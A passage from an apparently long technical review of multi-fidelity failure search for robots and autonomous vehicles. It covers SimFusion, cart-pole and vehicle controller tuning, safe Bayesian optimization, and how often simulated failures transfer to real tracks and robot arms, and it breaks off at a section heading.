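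SimFusion trains a classifier on scenarios run in both simulators to estimate the probability that the two simulators will agree on pass or fail, rather than predicting the safety margin. An evolutionary search creates new scenarios by combining and altering earlier ones that came close to failure. If the estimated probability of agreement is above 0.8, the scenario runs in the low-fidelity simulator, and otherwise it runs in the detailed one. The surrogate baseline uses the same search but replaces some detailed runs with predictions from a model trained on detailed runs. The table shows the average number of failures confirmed in the detailed simulator over six searches.

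| Test and time budget | Cheap simulator only | Detailed simulator only | Surrogate baseline | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking, 3 hours | 17 | 76 | 164 | 247 |
| Another car cuts in, 2.5 hours | 0 | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| Lane change in traffic, 6 hours | 6 | 16 | 37 | 44 |

A control experiment by Sorokin and colleagues suggests that the classifier contributes less to the gain than they claim. When they chose the simulator at random and left everything else unchanged, SimFusion's lead over this version was only 17% for Autoware Mini and 22% for FrenetiX. For the lane change, this implies that random choice found about 36 failures, compared with 16 for the detailed simulator alone. Mixing the two simulators at random therefore produced about 70% of the gain, and the paper doesn't explain why.

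The time budgets also exclude the time spent generating training data. For emergency braking, SimFusion needed 44 seconds per failure, or 62 seconds when the 7.4 hours of paired runs are spread over six searches. A tester who ran only one search would need about 152 seconds per failure, slightly more than the 142 seconds needed with the detailed simulator alone. SimFusion is faster overall from the second search onwards, as long as the classifier stays valid for the system under test.

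SimFusion also missed failures. Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the low-fidelity simulator and reran them in the high-fidelity one, where 20% of the emergency-braking scenarios and 16% of the lane-change scenarios failed. If that sample is representative, each emergency-braking search missed about 34 failures and found 247.

The paper is less clear about how the simulators disagree. It gives overall agreement as 78.5% for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX, but the precision and recall figures in a footnote imply that agreement was higher for FrenetiX. The footnote also implies that false alarms outnumbered missed failures, while the main text describes missed failures as more common. The main text and footnote agree that both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios.

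In all of these studies, the highest-fidelity level is a simulator or a formula. A confirmed failure is therefore one that a more detailed simulator reproduces, and the savings don't show how often the real machine would fail in the same scenario.

*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) includes a more realistic test, with real road images from the KITTI dataset as the high-fidelity data and synthetic copies of them as the low-fidelity data. The test checks only whether a vision system detects cars, so no robot moves. The method corrects a surrogate's prediction with nearby low-fidelity results, giving them more weight when they correlate well with the prediction.

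On KITTI, where the correlation was about 0.5, using the low-fidelity results raised the share of chosen scenarios that were failures at a moderate threshold from 14% to 24%, with the same number of samples. In a driving test based on the nuPlan dataset, where the correlation in the failure regions was only about 0.15, the low-fidelity results made little difference.

The method still found more failures than its competitors on nuPlan, so most of that lead must have come from how it chose scenarios. The same was partly true on KITTI. When Parashar and colleagues removed the part of the method that searches for unfamiliar scenarios, the share of failures rose from 24% to at least 30%, but the failures were less varied.

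## Putting the real robot at the top level

Three experiments tuned controllers by combining simulation with trials of a physical machine: the cart-pole study of Marco and colleagues, a later study on a car, and a benchmark with a small indoor robot. Tuning varies the controller's settings to find those that perform best, whereas a failure search keeps the controller fixed and varies the scenario. The surrogates work the same way in both, so these experiments are evidence of how well simulated results predict real ones. They provide little evidence of how fast a failure search would find failures, because someone tuning a controller is trying to avoid them.

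### A cart that balances a pole

Marco and colleagues used a commercial laboratory machine and its manufacturer's simulator. The search adjusted two numbers that set how strongly the controller design penalizes cart movement and motor effort. Each run lasted 30 s and received a penalty score that combined the machine's deviations from rest with the motor effort. They ran the search ten times with the simulator and ten times without it. The waiting times in the table count 30 s per physical run and 1 s per simulation.

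| Average per search | With the simulator | Physical runs only |
|---|---|---|
| Physical runs | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Simulations | 11.9 | 0 |
| Waiting time | 93 s | 105 s |
| Searches that found a stable controller | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The simulator cut the number of physical runs by 23% but the waiting time by only about 12%. If each physical run had taken four minutes, like the manual trials that Sandhu and colleagues timed, the same set of runs would have cut the waiting time by about 21%.

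The last row matters more. The controllers found with the simulator had a 33% lower cost on average, but that comparison counts each of the four failed searches at a fixed penalty of 0.06. If every successful search by either method had ended at a cost of about 0.027, the four failures would account for the entire 33% difference.

The physical-only searches may also have stopped too early. A search ended once its estimate of the best cost had settled over the last three runs. The model's initial estimate for any untested controller on the real machine was 0.06, the same as the penalty for an unstable one. If a search tried only unstable controllers, its estimate could stay the same and end the search. The average of 3.5 runs is close to the minimum for such a rule. With the simulator, the early runs were simulations, which identified many of the unstable settings before the first physical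 run. This part of the result is the most relevant to a failure search because the simulator helped predict where the real machine would fail.

The cart-pole machine was also unusually repeatable. The noise in its measured cost had a standard deviation of about 0.0002, roughly 1% of the cost of a good controller.

### A car on an oval track

*Efficient Learning of Vehicle Controller Parameters via Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (Zhao, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2025) tuned six settings of the steering controller in a Volkswagen Golf GTI. The car followed an oval path planned close to the limit of its tyres' grip. The objective to minimise combined the car's distance from the path, its heading error and how abruptly it steered.

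They first ran 80 simulations, half to explore the range and half to look for good settings. They then fitted a co-kriging model and tried 17 settings on the car, without running more simulations. Engineers in the car industry normally follow the same order, designing a controller in simulation and later adjusting it on a vehicle.

The best settings had a cost of 0.258 on the car, compared with 0.282 for the settings that were best in simulation and 0.351 for manually tuned ones. However, the best result came from the first of the 17 settings, which the model chose using only simulated data. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the simulations were useful, but it doesn't show that combining them with real results helped. Zhao and colleagues didn't run a search on the car without simulated data, and they don't report how much the cost varies between laps with the same settings.

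They did make the missing comparison in simulation, using one version of the car model as the real car and an altered version as the lower level. Co-kriging found good settings faster than both a single-level search and a model with a nonlinear link between the levels. With a 10% error in the tyre-force parameter, co-kriging still beat the single-level search, but it improved noticeably more slowly than with a 1% or 5% error.

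Five of the 17 settings made the real car leave the path by more than 3 m, which ended the lap. Zhao and colleagues call such settings highly detrimental to the learning process. In a failure search, results this severe would be the most useful, as long as the car survived them.

### A small robot in two rooms

Hossen and colleagues built a three-level benchmark around the TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot. The lowest level is the Gazebo simulator, the middle level is the real robot in a room without obstacles, and the top level is the same robot in a cluttered room with narrow passages. The search tunes 26 navigation settings. The benchmark includes only one simulator, so it doesn't test the full sequence from a crude simulator to a detailed one and then to a robot.

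The researchers ran 100 random combinations of settings at each level and fitted a model to most of the 300 recorded runs. The tuning methods they compared queried this model instead of the robot, so every search could be repeated 20 times without a great many real trials. But the methods could only find behaviour that the fitted model had captured. The model's predictions matched the recorded runs least well for the task completion rate, the measure closest to a failure.

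The benchmark also calculates its collision-risk score with a formula based on the navigation settings, such as the maximum speed and the clearance that the planner keeps around obstacles, rather than from recorded collisions. The same settings therefore get the same score in Gazebo and in the cluttered room, so the score can't reveal a scenario in which the simulated robot passes and the real one hits a chair.

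The cost of each run also comes from a formula, which sets a run in the cluttered room at 11 times the cost of one in the empty room and about 46 times the cost of one in Gazebo. A real run in an empty room is unlikely to take only an eleventh as long as one in a cluttered room. Even with these ratios, the multi-fidelity method of Hossen and colleagues accumulated only about 5% less regret than the single-level method on this task, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.26).

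### Noise, inexact settings and wear

Because of noise, a scenario near the boundary passes on some real runs and fails on others. Suppose the braking robot's margin in one scenario averages 5 cm, with a standard deviation of 10 cm. It will fail on about 31% of runs, but three runs in a row will all pass about a third of the time. A pass is therefore much weaker evidence than a failure, which proves that the robot can fail in that scenario. The tester should record every run separately and let the surrogate estimate both the average margin and the noise.

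The tester also can't set a scenario exactly. At top speed on the slipperiest floor, an extra 0.05 m/s reduces the braking robot's margin by about 7 cm, and a friction coefficient 0.01 lower than intended reduces it by about 8 cm. On floors with μ above 0.41, the same friction error has no effect. The noise in the margin is therefore largest at high speed and low friction, where the failures are, but a standard Gaussian process assumes equal noise everywhere.

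When sensors can measure a setting, it helps to run the robot first and then simulate the trial with the measured value. If the tester asked for 2.5 m/s and the robot reached 2.43, the paired simulation should use 2.43. Liu, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *Multi-Fidelity Policy Gradients Stabilize Data-Scarce Reinforcement Learning* while training a controller on a real Franka arm. They restarted the simulator at regular intervals from states recorded on the arm, so that the simulation didn't drift away from the arm's real motion.

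Even so, simulated and real runs matched poorly from step to step. The correlation between their training signals was only about 0.17 for individual steps, because events such as grasping happened at different times, but about 0.6 for totals over whole episodes. Liu and colleagues compared training signals, not safety margins. But a margin, like an episode total, is a single number for a whole run, so a small difference in timing should affect it less than it affects a step-by-step comparison.

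Friction is harder because the robot may have no sensor for it. Suppose the tester believes μ is 0.30 when it is really 0.25. At 2.5 m/s, the physics simulator gives a margin of 0.74 m for the assumed floor, while the real robot stops with 3 cm to spare. The surrogate counts the whole 0.71 m difference as the gap between the levels, but 0.21 m of it comes from the wrong friction value. A gentle braking test from 1 m/s would prevent this error. The robot would slow at 2.45 m/s² instead of the expected 2.94, and dividing the measured deceleration by 9.81 m/s² gives the true μ.

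Wear causes a similar problem. Because the search increasingly concentrates on risky scenarios, the tester may run the riskiest trials on the most worn tyres. Repeating a reference scenario every ten trials or so can detect the wear, but only if the scenario's margin depends on grip. If the tyres lose a tenth of their grip, the margin falls by about 8 cm at 2.0 m/s on a floor with μ = 0.3, but doesn't change at 2.5 m/s on a floor with μ = 0.6.

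Resetting the scene takes up most of a trial's time. Marco and colleagues avoided resets by using a standby controller to keep the pole balanced between experiments, but few failure searches can do that. The time each reset takes can also depend on the previous trial. Suppose there are three floors, changing the floor takes 20 minutes, and resetting and running the robot takes 2. Twelve trials take 264 minutes if the floor changes before every trial, but 84 if the trials are grouped by floor.

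An acquisition rule can allow for this by counting a floor change against the next trial only when that trial needs one. But grouping trials by floor ties each floor to one part of the session, so any wear during the session can be mistaken for an effect of the floor.

### Why safe optimization stops before the failure

Zhao and colleagues plan to avoid failed laps in future with *safe Bayesian optimization*. This method allows a trial only if the surrogate is confident that it will pass. In terms of the safety margin, a common form of the rule is

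m(x) − c·s(x) ≥ 0

The search starts from scenarios known to be safe. Each pass reduces the uncertainty nearby, so more scenarios meet the condition. Ghosh and colleagues' failure search uses the same lower bound in the opposite way, by running the scenario where it is lowest.

Simulator data can make a safe search faster. In the earlier co-kriging example, one simulation reduced the standard deviation of the real margin from 1 m to 0.44 m, so more scenarios would meet the condition before the first real trial. The table shows the highest speed the rule would allow for the braking robot on the slipperiest floor, with c = 2 and assuming the predicted margin is correct.

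| Standard deviation of the predicted margin | Highest speed allowed |
|---|---|
| 0.44 m | 1.55 m/s |
| 0.20 m | 1.98 m/s |
| 0.10 m | 2.14 m/s |
| 0.02 m | 2.26 m/s |

The real robot fails above 2.29 m/s. As the model improves, the search gets closer to that speed, but it never goes higher as long as the predictions are right. The search can therefore estimate where failures begin, which may be enough to set a speed limit. But it can't confirm a failure, or discover an unexpected one above that speed, such as the robot tipping over under hard braking.

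With c = 2 and normally distributed errors, each allowed trial has at most a 2.3% chance of failing, but the risk accumulates over trials. If a tester ran 20 trials at that limit with independent errors, the chance of at least one failure would be about 37%. A larger c reduces this risk but keeps the search further from the boundary.

The guarantee also depends on what the tester assumes about the gap. Suppose the tester trusts the physics simulator enough to assume the gap has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 cm. At top speed on the slipperiest floor, the simulated margin is 0.21 m, so the lower bound is 0.11 m and the rule allows the trial. The real robot then hits the obstacle at about 1.07 m/s. Adding simulator data to a safe search can therefore make it less safe if the assumed gap is too small.

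### Softer obstacles, lower speeds and early stops

A tester who wants to confirm failures can instead make them less harmful, but each way of doing so changes what the margin measures.

With the foam block suggested earlier, for example, the braking robot might push 10 cm into the foam before it stops. The measured margin would then be −0.10 m, but without the foam the robot would have travelled 0.29 m past the point of impact, so the correct margin is −0.29 m. The tester can calculate this from the impact speed, since a robot moving at 1.07 m/s and slowing at 1.96 m/s² needs 0.29 m to stop.

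The tester can avoid the collision by replacing the obstacle with a line on the floor and sending the line's position to the robot electronically. The tester can then measure the full overshoot with a tape measure. But the robot no longer has to detect anything, so the test would miss a failure caused by a glass door or a glossy black box.

Testing at lower speeds reduces the damage but may also prevent the failure. At 1.25 m/s on the slipperiest floor, the braking robot stops in 0.65 m, with 1.15 m to spare. Predicting the result at 2.5 m/s requires knowing how each part of that stopping distance grows with speed. If the whole distance doubled with the speed, the robot would pass with 0.50 m to spare, and if it quadrupled, the robot would fail by 0.79 m. It actually fails by 0.29 m, because the distance covered during the reaction delay doubles while the braking distance quadruples.

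Trials at two low speeds can separate the two parts, but small measurement errors cause large errors in the prediction. With runs at 1.0 and 1.25 m/s, a 1 cm error in the second stopping distance shifts the predicted margin at 2.5 m/s by 12 cm. Low-speed trials are therefore better for fitting the surrogate than for deciding whether the robot fails at full speed.

Stopping a run early hides how bad the failure would have been, as the fixed penalty did in the cart-pole study. Zhao and colleagues gave every unfinished lap a penalty of 1, whether the car would have drifted slightly further or spun. The corresponding penalty in their simulation study was 0.5. If they also used 0.5 for the simulations behind the real test, the two levels would differ by 0.5 for any setting that failed at both, only because of the penalties chosen. A surrogate for a failure search should instead treat a stopped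 run as a *censored* result, using the probability that the margin is below the stopping limit rather than an invented value.

Another option is to simulate the rest of the run from the robot's last recorded state. This gives a numerical margin, but the dangerous part of the run is simulated, so the surrogate should treat the result as a separate fidelity level. For the braking robot, ending the trial early wouldn't help, because the robot is already braking as hard as the floor allows.

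### A failure map that needs real trials

Some researchers map failures in simulation first and leave the real trials for later. In *ROBOGATE*, Kim (2026) ran a scripted pick-and-place controller in Isaac Sim while varying eight settings, including the object's mass and friction and the number of obstacles. For the Franka Panda arm, the first 10,000 runs covered the full range of settings, and another 10,000 concentrated on the region where the success rate was between 30% and 70%. The campaign, including 10,000 runs with a second arm, took less than 14 hours on one graphics card.

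From the Franka runs, Kim fitted a formula for the friction at which the arm succeeds half the time with an object of mass m, in kilograms:

μ* = (1.469 + 0.419·m) / (3.691 − 1.400·m)

For a 0.1 kg object, the formula gives a friction threshold of 0.43. For a 1 kg object, it gives 0.82, but the paper states 0.62. Above about 1.4 kg, the predicted threshold is higher than any friction value in the simulations.

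Kim plans 500 trials on a real Franka Panda, in both safe and dangerous regions, to find out whether the formula holds for the real arm or only the general pattern does. At the rate Sandhu and colleagues measured for manual tests, 500 trials would take about 34 hours. The tester would also need objects with known friction at the gripper, which is harder to arrange than setting the friction in a simulator.

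Even 500 trials provide limited information if each one records only a pass or a fail. With a 1 kg object and a friction of 0.62, the fitted model behind the formula predicts a success rate of about 38%, while the threshold stated in the text implies 50%. Telling those rates apart by two standard errors would take about 75 trials of that scenario alone. Recording how far the object slips in the gripper would give the surrogate more information from each trial, even when the arm doesn't drop the object.

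The same paper's results suggest that a single simulator is not a reliable basis for choosing the real trials. A version of GR00T N1.6, Nvidia's neural-network robot controller, succeeded in 97.65% of runs on a benchmark that uses MuJoCo and in none of ROBOGATE's 68 test scenarios. Kim attributes this to differences between the simulators, but the objects, scenes and camera views differed too. All seven neural-network controllers in the comparison scored zero, even in ordinary conditions, so a mismatch in how they received images or sent commands is also possible. The scripted controller passed all 68 scenarios, so the tasks were feasible. But if it took the objects' positions directly from the simulator, its success is not evidence that the camera images were adequate. Running a few of the ordinary scenarios on the real arm first would help show whether the test setup or the controller is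 at fault.

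## When a failure found cheaply is a real failure

A simulated failure *transfers* if the same scenario also fails at the top level; otherwise it is a false alarm. A simulator can also miss real failures, so a tester needs both the false-alarm rate and the miss rate to judge a lower-fidelity simulator, but an ordinary search measures only the false-alarm rate.

### Two rates

Suppose a tester runs the same scenarios at both levels and counts the four possible outcomes.

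| | Fails at the top level | Passes at the top level |
|---|---|---|
| Fails at the lower level | A | B (false alarms) |
| Passes at the lower level | C (missed failures) | D |

The *transfer rate*, A/(A + B), is the share of failures found at the lower fidelity that recur at the highest fidelity. *Coverage*, A/(A + C), is the share of failures at the highest fidelity that also appear at the lower one.

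The braking robot never fails in its physics simulator, so the simulator's coverage is zero and its transfer rate is undefined. The tester could instead flag every scenario with a simulated margin below some threshold. With a threshold of 0.3 m, every flagged scenario fails on the real robot, but the flags cover only about 10% of the real failures. A threshold of 0.5 m covers all of them, but about 15% of the flagged scenarios are false alarms.

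Researchers usually rerun only the failures that a search has found, which shows how many of those are real but not how many real failures the search missed. Every reported failure can therefore be confirmed even if the search missed most of the real ones. The reliability figures of Shahrooei and colleagues have this limit, while Sorokin and colleagues also reran a sample of passing scenarios.

Estimating C is hard because passes usually far outnumber failures. Suppose 2% of scenarios fail in simulation and 60% of those also fail on the robot. If 1.2% of the scenarios that pass in simulation fail on the robot, coverage is about 50%. The tester would need an average of about 80 real trials of these passing scenarios to find one missed failure.

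### The probability of transfer

Co-kriging gives a probability of transfer for each scenario. If the real margin is H = a·L + d, the simulated margin L is known exactly, and the gap d has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s, then

probability that the real robot fails = Φ(−a·L/s)

The table uses the values from the earlier example, a = 0.9 and s = 0.436 m.

| Simulated margin | Probability of a real failure |
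|---|---|
| −1.0 m | 98% |
| −0.2 m | 66% |
| 0 m | 50% |
| +0.5 m | 15% |

If the gap has mean b and repeated real runs vary with standard deviation σ, a single run fails with probability Φ(−(a·L + b)/√(s² + σ²)). With b = −0.3 m and σ = 0, the last figure in the table would rise from 15% to 37%.

Even closely matched levels can have modest transfer rates when failures are rare. Suppose the margins at both levels are normally distributed with a mean of 2 m, a standard deviation of 1 m and a correlation of 0.9. The robot then fails in 2.3% of scenarios at each level, and the transfer rate and coverage are both about 59%. With a mean of 3 m, the robot fails in 0.13% of scenarios, and both rates fall to about 45%. Most failures in these examples have margins only slightly below zero, so a modest difference between the levels is enough to turn them into successes.

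Searching for the lowest margin finds more severe failures, which should transfer to reality more often. But co-kriging assumes that the gap between simulated and real margins is equally variable everywhere, and a simulator fault can violate that assumption. For example, when a PhysX fault threw the can, the formula would have given the severe simulated failure an almost certain probability of being real.

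### When the levels have to agree

A deep violation in simulation is good evidence of a real failure only if its cause also exists on the real robot. For example, a half-kilogram bottle weighs 4.9 N. If a gripper's two fingers each squeeze it with 10 N, friction can support up to 20·μ newtons, where μ is the coefficient of friction, so the margin against slipping is 20·μ − 4.9 N. A simulator could avoid the contact physics by attaching the bottle to the gripper once the fingers close, but it would then never show a slip, however accurate the rest of it was.

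Suppose instead that the simulator does model friction. The margin is −2.9 N for the first bottle, at μ = 0.1, and −0.1 N for the second, at μ = 0.24. If the real friction coefficient is 0.05 higher than the simulated one, the gripper can hold an extra 1 N, so the first bottle still slips but the second doesn't.

Small differences between levels also matter more if they grow during the run. Starting the braking robot 1 cm closer to the obstacle reduces its margin by 1 cm. But in a task where errors double every half second, a 1 mm difference would grow to about a metre in five seconds. Errors are more likely to grow this way when the robot must react to what its earlier actions did to an object.

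In *X2Real* (2026), a controller succeeded in 80% of simulated runs and 100% of real ones on a more forgiving task, because it could try several times. Placing a pair of glasses required more precision, and a poor first attempt could fold the legs and leave the glasses in a state the controller couldn't handle. In a task like this, a small simulation error early in the run can cause a false alarm. Measuring the margin at the first slip, as well as at the end of the task, would help the tester see where the fidelity levels diverge.

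If a robot uses cameras, its controller also has to perceive the scene the same way at both levels, and glare makes this difficult. Tilting a glossy plate by 2° turns the reflected light by 4°, which moves the bright spot by about 7 cm at a camera 1 m away. If the plate's angle is slightly wrong in the simulator, the simulated glare could blind the camera in the wrong scenario. Even if the angle is correct, a real camera might adjust its exposure and lose a dark object elsewhere in the image.

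A controller that doesn't recognize a simulated scene may also pass by doing nothing. *MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested robot-arm controllers in simulation with rules against dropping, toppling or spilling objects. Controllers without extra training on the tasks broke no rule in 78% to 83% of runs, but in half to four-fifths of those safe runs the arm never touched a task object. If the same controller recognized the real scene and started moving, its simulated pass would be no evidence that it was safe. A tester can detect this by recording whether the robot attempted the task.

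### Adapting a cheap failure to a detailed simulator

A scenario that narrowly passes at the higher level may be close to one that fails. Koren and colleagues searched for such failures in their pedestrian-crossing simulation. Their method, *adaptive stress testing*, trains a neural network to cause a collision, preferably through likely events, by controlling the pedestrian's movements and the sensor noise.

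The search finds a collision in the low-fidelity simulator. It then starts the detailed simulator ten steps before the end of that run and trains the network to cause a collision from there. Each time the network succeeds, the search moves the starting point back four steps, until the network can cause a collision from the beginning of the run. The table compares this method with training in the detailed simulator from the start.

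| What the cheap level changed | Detailed steps, direct search | Detailed steps, adapted failure | Cheap steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer time steps | 44,800 | 15,230 | 25,600 |
| Values rounded to one decimal place | 46,800 | 2,840 | 57,200 |
| Pedestrian tracking switched off | 44,800 | 2,750 | 112,000 |
| Simple noise instead of a simulated lidar | 135,000 | 6,330 | 100,000 |

The adapted searches in the first three rows also reused the network trained in the cheap simulator. Without that network, they needed 13,320 to 19,760 detailed steps. The savings in total computation depend on how fast the cheap simulator is. In the tracking case, the method saved 42,050 detailed steps by using 112,000 cheap ones, so it reduced the total only if a cheap step took less than about 38% of the computation of a detailed one.

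Koren and colleagues also found a collision in Nvidia's DriveSim after 4,060 steps, which took 10 hours. At that speed, the 44,800 steps of the first direct search would take about 110 hours. They didn't run a direct search in DriveSim for comparison.

These results suggest that a failure in a low-fidelity simulator can lead to a similar one in a detailed simulator, but they don't show how often failures transfer, because the method changes the scenario until a failure occurs. All the tests also used the same simple driving model, which ignores pedestrians until they are in the street, so the low-fidelity and detailed simulators shared an obvious weakness.

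The method rejects a failure from the low-fidelity simulator as a false alarm if moving the starting point back five times in a row doesn't cause a collision. The first attempts are short, so many rejections should take little computation. But a rejection can be wrong. In some cases, Koren and colleagues found no failure with the reused network but found one with a new network.

They also warn that some failures in the detailed simulator may have no close counterpart in the low-fidelity one, and that starting the search from low-fidelity failures could make those harder to find. They consider this acceptable when the aim is to find one likely, instructive failure, but say it could be a critical flaw when estimating the total probability of failure.

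### From a simulator to a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, recreated simulated scenarios on a test track in California. A Lincoln MKZ running Apollo, an open-source driving system, turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian dummy crossed, hesitated and continued. The team varied when the dummy started, how far it walked before hesitating and how long it waited. The simulator used a *digital twin* of the track, a virtual copy built from scans of the site.

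The car met the requirement if its centre stayed more than 2.5 m from the pedestrian, so the safety margin is the smallest distance between the two minus 2.5 m. About 2% of 1,294 simulations failed. The team chose two scenarios that failed (F), three that passed but were close to failures (M) and two that passed and were surrounded by other passes (S), then repeated each on the track.

| Scenario | Simulated margin | Margins on the track |
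|---|---|---|
| F1 | −0.27 m | −0.44, −0.26, 1.52, 3.69 m |
| F2 | −0.59 m | −0.06, 0.74, −0.92, −0.26 m |
| M1 | 1.55 m | 4.70, 5.39 m |
| M2 | 2.28 m | 0.90, 5.51, 11.88, 5.55, 5.98 m |
| M3 | 3.35 m | −0.56, 3.86, 3.23 m |
| S1 | 2.95 m | 0.29, 6.00, 5.35 m |
| S2 | 3.45 m | 3.86, 6.50 m |

Five of the eight track runs of F1 and F2 failed, a transfer rate of 62.5%. Both scenarios failed at least once, so the rate by scenario is 100%. A tester should therefore state whether the rate refers to runs or scenarios. Even if the eight runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the rate by run would be about 31% to 86%.

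Most of the difference between simulation and track came from variation between track runs. Repeats of the same scenario had a standard deviation of about 2.6 m, compared with 2.8 m for the differences between track and simulated margins. The simulated violations were much smaller, at 0.27 and 0.59 m. With a = 1 and the observed average gap of 1.5 m, the transfer formula predicts that about a third of the F1 and F2 runs would fail. The actual share was higher, but eight runs of two scenarios are too few to show that the formula is wrong.

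The only missed failure was in M3, which had the second-largest simulated margin of the seven scenarios. The team had still classed it as marginal because similar scenarios failed in simulation.

One of the 15 track runs of passing scenarios failed. If the same share of all the passing simulations failed on the track, simulation would have missed about 85 failures and found only 16 that transferred, a coverage of 16%. This estimate is probably too low, because ten of the 15 runs used scenarios chosen for being close to failures. The five runs of S1 and S2 all passed, but that is too few to rule out a failure rate of 1% or 2%, which would still mean many missed failures.

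The same scenario can also fail for different reasons. Fremont and colleagues replayed the track data and concluded that in the first run of F1, when the car hit the dummy, the software had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In the second run, the planner appeared to be at fault. In several of the failed runs, it alternated between yielding to the pedestrian and trying to go first. Engineers who fix the cause they see in simulation therefore still have to rerun the scenario on the track.

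Some of the variation arose because an operator had to start the dummy by hand. To separate this from simulator error, the team extracted the actual settings from four track runs and simulated each run five times. The largest differences between real and simulated trajectories were still about 5 to 11 metres or seconds, compared with about 1 to 4 between repeated simulations. The track work took about eight people a full day, half of it for setup, and produced around 25 runs.

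### One pedestrian detector in two simulators

Transfer rates also depend on how the tester chose the scenarios. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) used two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, to test a system that warns drivers about pedestrians. They varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, direction and speed. A scenario counted as a safety violation if the car hit or nearly hit the pedestrian and the system failed to detect them.

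An evolutionary search found 400 dangerous scenarios in each simulator, and the team reran each set in the other one.

| Where the search ran | Violation in both | PreScan only | Pro-SiVIC only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 78 | 151 | 38 | 133 |
| Pro-SiVIC | 212 | 0 | 24 | 164 |

Only 34% of the violations that the search found in PreScan recurred in Pro-SiVIC, compared with 90% in the opposite direction. If we treat PreScan as the low-fidelity simulator throughout, its transfer rate is 34% and its coverage is 67% in the first set of scenarios, but they are 100% and 90% in the second set, with the same two simulators.

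Selection could explain much of this difference. A search in PreScan looks for scenarios with low margins in PreScan, including scenarios whose margins are low because of PreScan's errors. A transfer rate measured on the results of one search may therefore not apply to another search, even with the same simulators.

In 106 of the 151 false alarms, the car and pedestrian no longer came close enough in Pro-SiVIC for the scenario to count as dangerous. In the other 45, they came close enough, but the system detected the pedestrian. Small differences in motion therefore caused more false alarms than differences in detection, although Borg and colleagues had simplified the scene to a straight road and one pedestrian, without nearby buildings. The pedestrian also wore different clothes and ran differently in the two simulators.

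A broader pattern did transfer. Every scenario in which the car travelled at 20 m/s or more was a violation, whichever simulator the search had used. Agreement between simulators can also help select failures for real trials. In *Two is Better Than One* (2023), failures that appeared in two driving simulators were more likely to recur on a digital twin.

### Why matching averages are not enough

Studies of robot arms usually compare the average success rates of several controllers in simulation and reality. A high correlation means that controllers that do well in one tend to do well in the other, but it doesn't show whether each controller fails in the same scenarios in both.

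Suppose three controllers fail in 20%, 40% and 60% of scenarios, both in simulation and in reality. The correlation between their average scores in simulation and in reality is 1. But the first controller's real failures could all be in scenarios that it passed in simulation, giving a transfer rate of zero. In general, if shares f and g of the scenarios fail at the two levels, the share that fails at both can be anywhere from max(0, f + g − 1) to min(f, g). The rarer the failures, the less we can infer about transfer from the averages.

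Correlation is also unaffected by constant differences in scale. On a dish-stacking task in *SimFoundry* (2026), three controllers had success rates of 100%, 100% and 40% in real runs, and 34%, 64% and 0% in simulation. The correlation between the real and simulated rates is 0.88, although every simulated failure of the first two controllers was a false alarm because neither failed in the real test.

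Some correlations don't involve matched scenarios. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between its simulated results for picking up objects and 752 real trials from a separate benchmark. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025), which used matched starting positions, found correlations of at least 0.897 for soft objects. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) used 20 matched starting positions per task and also found strong correlations with a learned simulator. Matched runs could provide both transfer rates, but correlating averages discards the pairing.

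*SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) reports paired results for five controllers, each run on a low-cost robot arm and in a simulated copy with the same 45 object layouts. The simulator ranked the controllers in the same order as the real arm did, but 57 runs that passed in simulation failed on the real arm, and 10 that failed in simulation passed on the real arm.

Of the 99 simulated failures, 89 recurred on the real arm, a transfer rate of 90%. But there were 146 real failures, so the simulator found only 61% of them. One reason it missed some is that the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the arm could easily push it out of place. One controller put a single object in the bin in all nine simulated runs, but in only three of nine real runs.

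The 90% transfer rate is also partly due to the arm's high failure rate. The real arm failed in 65% of all runs, so even a randomly chosen run would probably have failed. Suppose the robot failed in only 2% of scenarios, while the simulator still predicted 61% of real failures and wrongly predicted failure in 13% of real passes. The transfer rate would then fall to about 9%. A tester can't assume that a transfer rate measured on difficult tasks will hold for a mature robot that rarely fails.

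In a separate comparison, Hickok trained one controller on real data and another on simulated data, then matched 906 of their runs by task and objects. Across 15 combinations of task and object type, the two controllers' success rates had a correlation of 0.86, but individual outcomes agreed only 66% of the time. For placing one object next to another, outcomes agreed 49% of the time, about what chance would produce. Average success rates can therefore be similar even when individual outcomes often differ. The controllers and starting positions differed, so this is weaker evidence about the simulator.

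A strong correlation in one setup may not hold in another, either. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) notes that the original evaluation of SIMPLER, a simulator for robot arms, reported a strong correlation with real results. Hickok cites a later test with five controllers and 1,115 real runs, in which SIMPLER's ranking of the controllers agreed only weakly with their ranking in the real runs.

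Even for averages, a simulator that predicts task success well may not predict safety violations well. Peng and colleagues compared simulation with a real Franka arm under twelve matched conditions, with 30 runs each. The correlation was 0.91 for task success but only 0.09 for the rate of safety violations. Noise may explain part of the low correlation. With only twelve conditions, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.6, and a 20% violation rate measured over 30 runs has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Still, a tester looking for dropped or spilled objects can't rely on the high correlation for task success.

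Failures found in a learned video model can also be real. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports that the Gemini Robotics Team searched for unsafe behaviour in its Veo simulator and then reproduced some of it on the physical robot. To calculate a transfer rate, a tester would also have to count the simulated failures that were tried on the robot but did not recur. To estimate coverage, they would need real trials of scenarios that looked safe in the videos.

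## How a dangerous difference between levels is missed

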